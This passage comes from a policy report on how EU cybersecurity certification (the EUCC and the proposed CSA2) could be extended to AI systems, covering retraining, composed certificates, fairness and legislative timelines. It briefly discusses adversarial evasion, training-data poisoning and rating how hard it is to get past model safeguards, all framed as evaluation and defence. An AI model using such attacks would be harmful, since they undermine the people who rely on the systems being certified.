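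MindSpore's developers report that, for text recognition, one model that locates text in images was only 66% accurate under attack, and their methods for detecting adversarial examples were over 95% accurate. Even if the vendor's own figures are right, an attacker who can try many times has a good chance of evading detection.

Conventional products can also fail in ways that evaluators did not foresee. Patel cites a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. Researchers also found a serious cryptographic flaw, ROCA, in chips certified at high assurance levels. So an AI certificate would not have to be perfect to be as good as existing ones. However, evaluators of those products could reasonably hope that no easy attack existed, while evaluators of an image classifier should expect to find one and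 plan the evaluation around how much effort it takes.

### Certifying a model that changes

An EUCC certificate covers one exact version of a product, but developers often retrain AI models. Pascu lists retraining and continuous learning among the main challenges, though the two are quite different in practice.

A system with continuous learning keeps training on data from its everyday use. Bezombes and colleagues warn that this makes data poisoning easy, because the quality of the data is very hard to check in real time. A high-risk system of this kind would need continuous data checks, monitoring and validation, and possibly continuous certification. They thought this was conceivable but still a matter for research, and no existing certificate works this way.

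Occasional retraining is more manageable. The clinic could switch off learning during use and release each retrained model as a numbered version. Under the EUCC, each new version would probably count as a major change, since new parameters can affect the model's resistance to every attack. The clinic and the laboratory could agree on the attacks and pass marks in advance to make each re-evaluation faster.

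Testing would still be expensive. Nessler and colleagues require that the developers have learned nothing from the test samples. A clinic that used its test results to improve the next model would therefore need new X-rays for the next test. With four releases a year and 3,000 X-rays for each, it would need 12,000 X-rays a year.

A scheme could also certify the process that produces new versions and examine only a sample of them. Patel considers this option for all frequently updated software, along with certifying a small, stable core and letting the rest change. Patel thinks each option gives up part of what a certificate now means, and that neither is ready for use.

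Huawei seems to have made retraining the customer's responsibility. The certificate database sec-certs lists it among the assumptions for MindSpore 1.2 and among the objectives that the product's operating environment must meet. This is acceptable for a toolkit, but for a finished medical product it would leave one of the things buyers most need to know about out of the evaluation.

### When the problem lies outside the certified part

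A wrong diagnosis could result from poisoned training data, a break-in at the cloud platform, a badly calibrated X-ray machine or a doctor who trusts the tool too much. A certificate for the program and its model might cover none of these.

The usual solution is to combine certificates. Smart-card evaluators do this routinely. One laboratory evaluates the chip, and whoever evaluates the software on it can reuse the results. ENISA's proposal to design products for "dynamic composition" takes a similar approach. The clinic could combine a cloud certificate for the platform with an EUCC certificate for the tool.

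This kind of evaluation would have to check carefully for gaps between the evaluation of the platform and the evaluation of the tool. The platform's evaluators could confirm that outsiders cannot change the clinic's training data, but they would not know whether the data was already poisoned when the clinic uploaded it. The tool's evaluators would examine only the finished model. Bezombes and colleagues found that the traceability of data and AI components remained largely unaddressed in practice, even though several standards and drafts covered it. The clinic could therefore hold both certificates and still have a poisoned model, unless one of the evaluations covers where the data came from.

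### Certifying more than security

ENISA limited its study to cybersecurity but found the boundary hard to draw. Checks on data quality, for example, make a model more accurate and help to catch poisoned data. Other organisations have tried to cover everything. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Winter and colleagues at the Austrian testing company TÜV Austria and the Johannes Kepler University Linz, proposed a certification process that covers software security, performance, data quality, data protection and ethics. The process was initially meant only for low-risk applications of supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples.

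*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) tests a broad catalogue, a public questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, on a real system. The system recognised viewers' facial expressions in an art installation, where a film about a riot changed according to their emotions. Its neural network had only 15,640 parameters and distinguished anger, fear, calm and surprise.

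The team rated the system's risks in six areas and examined two of them, reliability and fairness, in detail. They judged that the system could pass on reliability after better testing and documentation, but would need major improvements to pass on fairness because its developers had not defined any fairness metrics or the groups to compare. The questionnaire was thorough but slow to complete, and some questions were nearly duplicates. It relied entirely on documents and did not require a code review.

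This was a hard case for the catalogue because the development team had moved on and the researchers had to guess some details, including which version of the model the installation used. They also rated safety and security as low-risk and did not examine them further, so the trial provides no evidence about resistance to attacks. It does suggest that a Common Criteria evaluation has a clear advantage over this kind of audit because the laboratory tests the product itself.

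Laboratories can already use nearly all of this method to evaluate the conventional security around a model, such as access control, logs and signed updates. To evaluate resistance to attacks on the model itself, they can keep the security target, the independent testing and the points system, but they need AI-specific requirements, attacks and ratings.

Accidents involve no attacker, so the AVA_VAN scale is of no use for certifying safety. An evaluator would need a precise description of the intended use, a maximum failure rate and enough random samples. To certify fairness, someone must decide which groups to compare and which differences are acceptable. A laboratory can measure those differences, but it has no special authority to decide which ones society should accept.

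Dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone carry out cyberattacks, are further still from what the Common Criteria were designed for. A security evaluation examines whether outsiders can make a product misbehave, but a model with dangerous capabilities can do harm while working as its user intends. Evaluators would have to find out the most that a model can do, and if they fail to get a dangerous result, they may not have tried the right approach. They could still use the points system to rate the time, skill and access that someone needs to get past the safeguards developers put around such a model.

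## Can the EU produce an AI scheme in useful time?

The EU has no certification scheme for AI, and the Commission doesn't seem to have requested one. The EUCC took 55 months from request to adoption. The AI Act's first high-risk duties apply from December 2027, so an AI scheme would have to be adopted much faster to help providers meet them from the start.

### How a scheme becomes law

Article 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) tells ENISA to draft certification schemes, follow developments in standards, recommend technical specifications where no standard exists, and evaluate adopted schemes. ENISA can't adopt a scheme, and it can start a new one only at the request of the Commission or the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, which consists of the member states' certification authorities. Its feasibility study on AI therefore doesn't start work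 on a scheme.

| Step | What happens | Who can delay or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Work programme (Article 47) | The Commission lists priorities and types of product for future schemes | The Commission, by publishing late or leaving a type of product out |
| Request (Article 48) | The Commission asks ENISA for a draft; in justified cases, it or the member states' group can request a scheme outside the programme | The Commission, by not asking; ENISA, which can refuse the group's requests if it gives reasons |
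| Draft (Article 49) | ENISA consults stakeholders and sets up a working group of public and private experts | ENISA and its experts, because these articles set no deadline |
| Opinion (Article 49) | The member states' group comments on the draft | Formally nobody, because ENISA can proceed without the opinion or against it |
| Adoption (Article 49) | The Commission turns the draft into an implementing act, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on it | The Commission, which "may" adopt a scheme but doesn't have to; the committee, by voting against it |

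The European Parliament has no vote. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, can each ask for information about a draft every quarter.

Member states get two chances to object, and only the second is binding. A government that fails to persuade ENISA can still oppose the scheme in the committee, so ENISA and the Commission have good reason to seek broad agreement early, even if that takes years.

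### One adopted scheme

The first work programme was due by 28 June 2020. The European Commission published the *Union Rolling Work Programme for European cybersecurity certification* (2024) on 7 February 2024, a week after the EUCC's adoption. By then, it had requested three schemes without a programme.

| Scheme | Start | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EUCC | Requested in mid-2019 | Adopted in January 2024; first certificates announced in April 2025 |
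| Cloud services (EUCS) | Requested in November 2019 | Final draft pending in February 2026 |
| 5G networks | Requested before February 2024 | Not adopted by January 2026 |
| Digital identity wallets | Named as a likely request in February 2024 | Not adopted by January 2026; national schemes can fill the gap |
| Managed security services, such as incident response | Required a change to the Cybersecurity Act, which lawmakers made in December 2024 | Not adopted by January 2026 |

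The cloud scheme has now taken longer than the EUCC did, mostly for political reasons. The information on its final draft comes from the research firm Cullen International.

Member states disagreed about whether the cloud scheme should include sovereignty requirements, such as keeping data in the EU and out of reach of foreign law. Supporters argue that technical security isn't enough. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, US authorities can order an American provider to hand over data it stores in Europe. Access controls and encryption help little if the provider holds the keys and has to comply.

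Opponents reply that American companies supply most of Europe's cloud services, so strict requirements could exclude many established products, raise customers' costs and provoke trading partners. They also argue that a certificate should describe a product's security, and that a provider's nationality is a poor indicator of it.

Both sides have a reasonable case, and ENISA's technical experts had no way to settle the dispute. An AI scheme could easily face the same dispute, since many European products rely on American or Chinese models.

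### The Commission's own evaluation

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2026) covers ENISA and the certification framework. It gives the evaluation period as 2019 to 2023 in one place and 2017 to 2023 in another, but both periods end before the first EUCC certificate was issued.

Consultants did the underlying study. They sent 856 personal invitations to a survey and received 209 responses, 70 of them from people involved with certification. They also held 13 interviews on certification with 31 people, ran two workshops and analysed 41 responses to a public call for evidence. Industry is thinly represented in the interviews, as only three of nine members of the official stakeholder group responded. The Commission found "a certain positive bias" in the consultants' assessment of ENISA, because so many of their interviewees worked there.

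The evaluation attributes part of the EUCC's delay to the framework itself. The approval procedures were complicated, responsibilities were unclear and nobody had made an EU scheme before. Officials struggled to turn ENISA's draft into a legal text and to convert an agreement between national authorities into EU law.

Other causes lay outside the framework's design:

- the pandemic and geopolitical tensions
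- the proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, which shifted the Commission's priorities
- staff turnover and shortages at the Commission
- a general shortage of cybersecurity specialists, which left between 10% and 26% of ENISA's posts empty from 2017 to 2023

An AI scheme should benefit from experience with the EUCC. But the EUCC started with an international standard, working laboratories and decades of practice, whereas an AI scheme would start without agreement on which attacks to test or what counts as a pass. The European Commission says missing standards were already one of the obstacles to schemes for 5G and cloud computing.

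The Commission's 2017 impact assessment estimated that a Common Criteria certificate required about six months and €20,000 at the lowest level, and up to two years and at least €500,000 at higher levels. Manufacturers often had to certify the same product in several countries. The Commission promised that the new framework would cut costs by up to 80% for smart meters. According to the evaluation, it is too early to measure the actual costs and benefits, but there are large differences between countries. One member state used seven times as many staff as another for similar work on issuing certificates.

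The findings on added value are more positive. Most of the member-state representatives interviewed thought the framework had improved harmonisation, and 92% of survey respondents believed that member states alone could not have made certification more streamlined and cost-effective. But the respondents had no certificates to judge by, so their answers mostly show what they expected from the framework, and national experts called its strengths "potential".

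### AI in the work programme

The 2024 work programme mentions the AI Act only in its introduction, as one of several laws that may affect certification "in a longer term". It names identity wallets and managed security services as likely requests, and lists other areas for reflection:

- the internet of things and industrial control systems
- secure development processes
- cryptographic mechanisms
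- fixed-time evaluation, in which evaluators work within a predefined amount of time

AI is not on the list. The stakeholder group had suggested further areas, including smart-city data and drone command systems, but the programme's account of the group's opinion doesn't mention AI either.

Two of the areas, secure development and fixed-time evaluation, could still be useful for AI. A scheme for secure development could certify how a company builds and updates its models. Fixed-time evaluation is meant for products that need less assurance, and the European Commission thinks it could suit software with frequent updates. A clinic that retrains its diagnostic tool every three months might find a short, predictable evaluation more practical than a full one under the EUCC, though the clinic would learn less about how well the tool resists determined attackers.

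The Commission must update the programme at least every three years, so a new version is due by February 2027. That version would be an obvious place to announce an AI scheme, although the Commission can also request one that isn't in the programme.

### What CSA2 would change

In January 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act. The proposal is known as CSA2, and the explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) describes several changes to certification:

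- ENISA would have 12 months to deliver a draft after a detailed request, and later steps would have their own time limits.
- A maintenance process would keep adopted schemes up to date, with fees covering part of the cost.
- ENISA could write technical specifications, and schemes could refer to them.
- Schemes could cover an organisation's "cyber posture", meaning its overall security, as well as products, services and processes.

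The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* says in its summary that schemes could be developed within 12 months by default. A finished scheme would take longer, because the 12 months cover only ENISA's draft. The EUCC was also delayed after that stage, when officials had to turn the draft into law.

Under the plan, ENISA's budget would average €49 million a year from 2028 to 2034, 81.5% more than in 2025, and the agency would gain 118 full-time posts. Most of its new tasks have little to do with certification, though, so it is unclear how many of the new staff would work on schemes.

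The memorandum mentions that AI is changing cyberattack and defence but doesn't announce an AI scheme. ENISA's power to write technical specifications may matter most for AI, since the agency could use it to supply some of the missing attacks and ratings.

CSA2 also tries to prevent another dispute like the one over the cloud scheme. Certification would cover only technical risks, according to Cullen International, and a separate part of the law would deal with risky foreign suppliers. The division is sensible, but both parts are in the same bill, so a dispute about suppliers could still delay the changes to certification.

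### Industry's objections

Industry groups broadly agree that the current system is too slow. A German industry paper, *cybersecurity act 2*, calls the development of schemes "impractical, slow, bureaucratic and costly" and argues that the Commission should concentrate on the Cyber Resilience Act instead. The employers' federation BusinessEurope wants certification to stay voluntary and ENISA to be judged partly on how many companies use its schemes (*Cybersecurity Act II Position Paper*, 2026).

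The most detailed criticism is in *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE. The association calls it a "security paradox" that a safer, patched version of a product can lack a certificate, and it wants a continuous certification model that accounts for updates and patches. Such a model would particularly help AI developers, but CSA2's maintenance process doesn't obviously provide it, since it updates schemes rather than individual products' certificates.

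DIGITALEUROPE also opposes letting ENISA write its own technical specifications. It argues that ENISA could duplicate the standards bodies' work and would have a conflict of interest if it helped draft standards that it later had to assess. The objection about conflict of interest seems right for any product, but the one about duplication is weaker for AI, where evaluators still lack many of the methods they need.

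A third complaint is about consultation. CSA2 would abolish the stakeholder group and create a European Cybersecurity Certification Assembly, which would meet only once a year. DIGITALEUROPE considers this too little and asks for a permanent advisory body that can comment on drafts.

Companies that sell worldwide also worry about paying for the same evaluation twice. BusinessEurope warns against isolation from international standards. DIGITALEUROPE wants companies with an equivalent international certificate to receive a presumption of conformity or a smaller EU evaluation. CSA2 allows international recognition based on equivalence, but there is not yet much to recognise for AI. A European scheme with its own tests could leave developers with certificates that buyers elsewhere ignore.

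### Where CSA2 stands

Parliament and the Council must both agree to CSA2. Parliament's industry committee is responsible for it, and the committee's rapporteur, the Green member Markéta Gregorová, leads the work on the text.

The Council of the European Union's May *Progress report* (2026) records general support for the certification changes, but member states wanted a larger role throughout the process and questioned some of the deadlines. These requests could undo some of the gain in speed, because the cloud scheme stalled over disagreements between the same governments.

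The rules on foreign suppliers proved more controversial. Member states have reportedly dropped the plan to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks (Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, 2026; Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei could still face restrictions in critical infrastructure. This may make a deal easier, but neither Parliament nor the Council seems to have adopted a formal position by early December 2026.

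### Schemes and the pace of AI

If the Commission requested an AI scheme in January 2027 and work proceeded at the EUCC's pace, it would adopt the scheme in August 2031. The first certificates would follow in autumn 2032, almost five years after the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027. Even if CSA2's 12-month limit already applied, ENISA would deliver its draft in January 2028, after those duties begin, and the opinion, the vote and the evaluations would still have to follow. By contrast, the draft harmonised standard for AI cybersecurity is due for publication in January 2027.

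A late scheme could still be useful, because the duties continue and companies will keep bringing new systems to market. A bigger problem is that the technology may have changed by then. When the Commission requested the EUCC in mid-2019, OpenAI's latest language model was GPT-2. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, all before the Commission adopted the EUCC. Work on an AI scheme with the same timetable would have begun before prompt injection became a well-known attack in 2022.

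A scheme doesn't have to change with every new model. Rules about who may issue certificates, what evidence a manufacturer provides and how authorities supervise laboratories could last for many years. Lists of attacks and guidance on rating them would need updating much more often, so it would make sense to keep them in separate documents that ENISA can revise without a new implementing act.

Individual certificates are harder to keep up to date. Certifying even Blancco's simple file eraser took about fourteen months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. If a company builds a hiring system on another developer's model, the developer could replace that model before the laboratory finishes evaluating the system. The company would then have to keep using the older version, if the developer still offers it, or submit the new one for evaluation.

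The quickest option is probably to use the EUCC as it stands. A group of manufacturers or a public authority could write a protection profile for one narrow type of AI system and have it certified for use at the "substantial" level. This would require no Commission request, no new scheme and no committee vote. Whoever writes the profile would still have to define the attacks and pass marks, but they could start before CSA2 becomes law.
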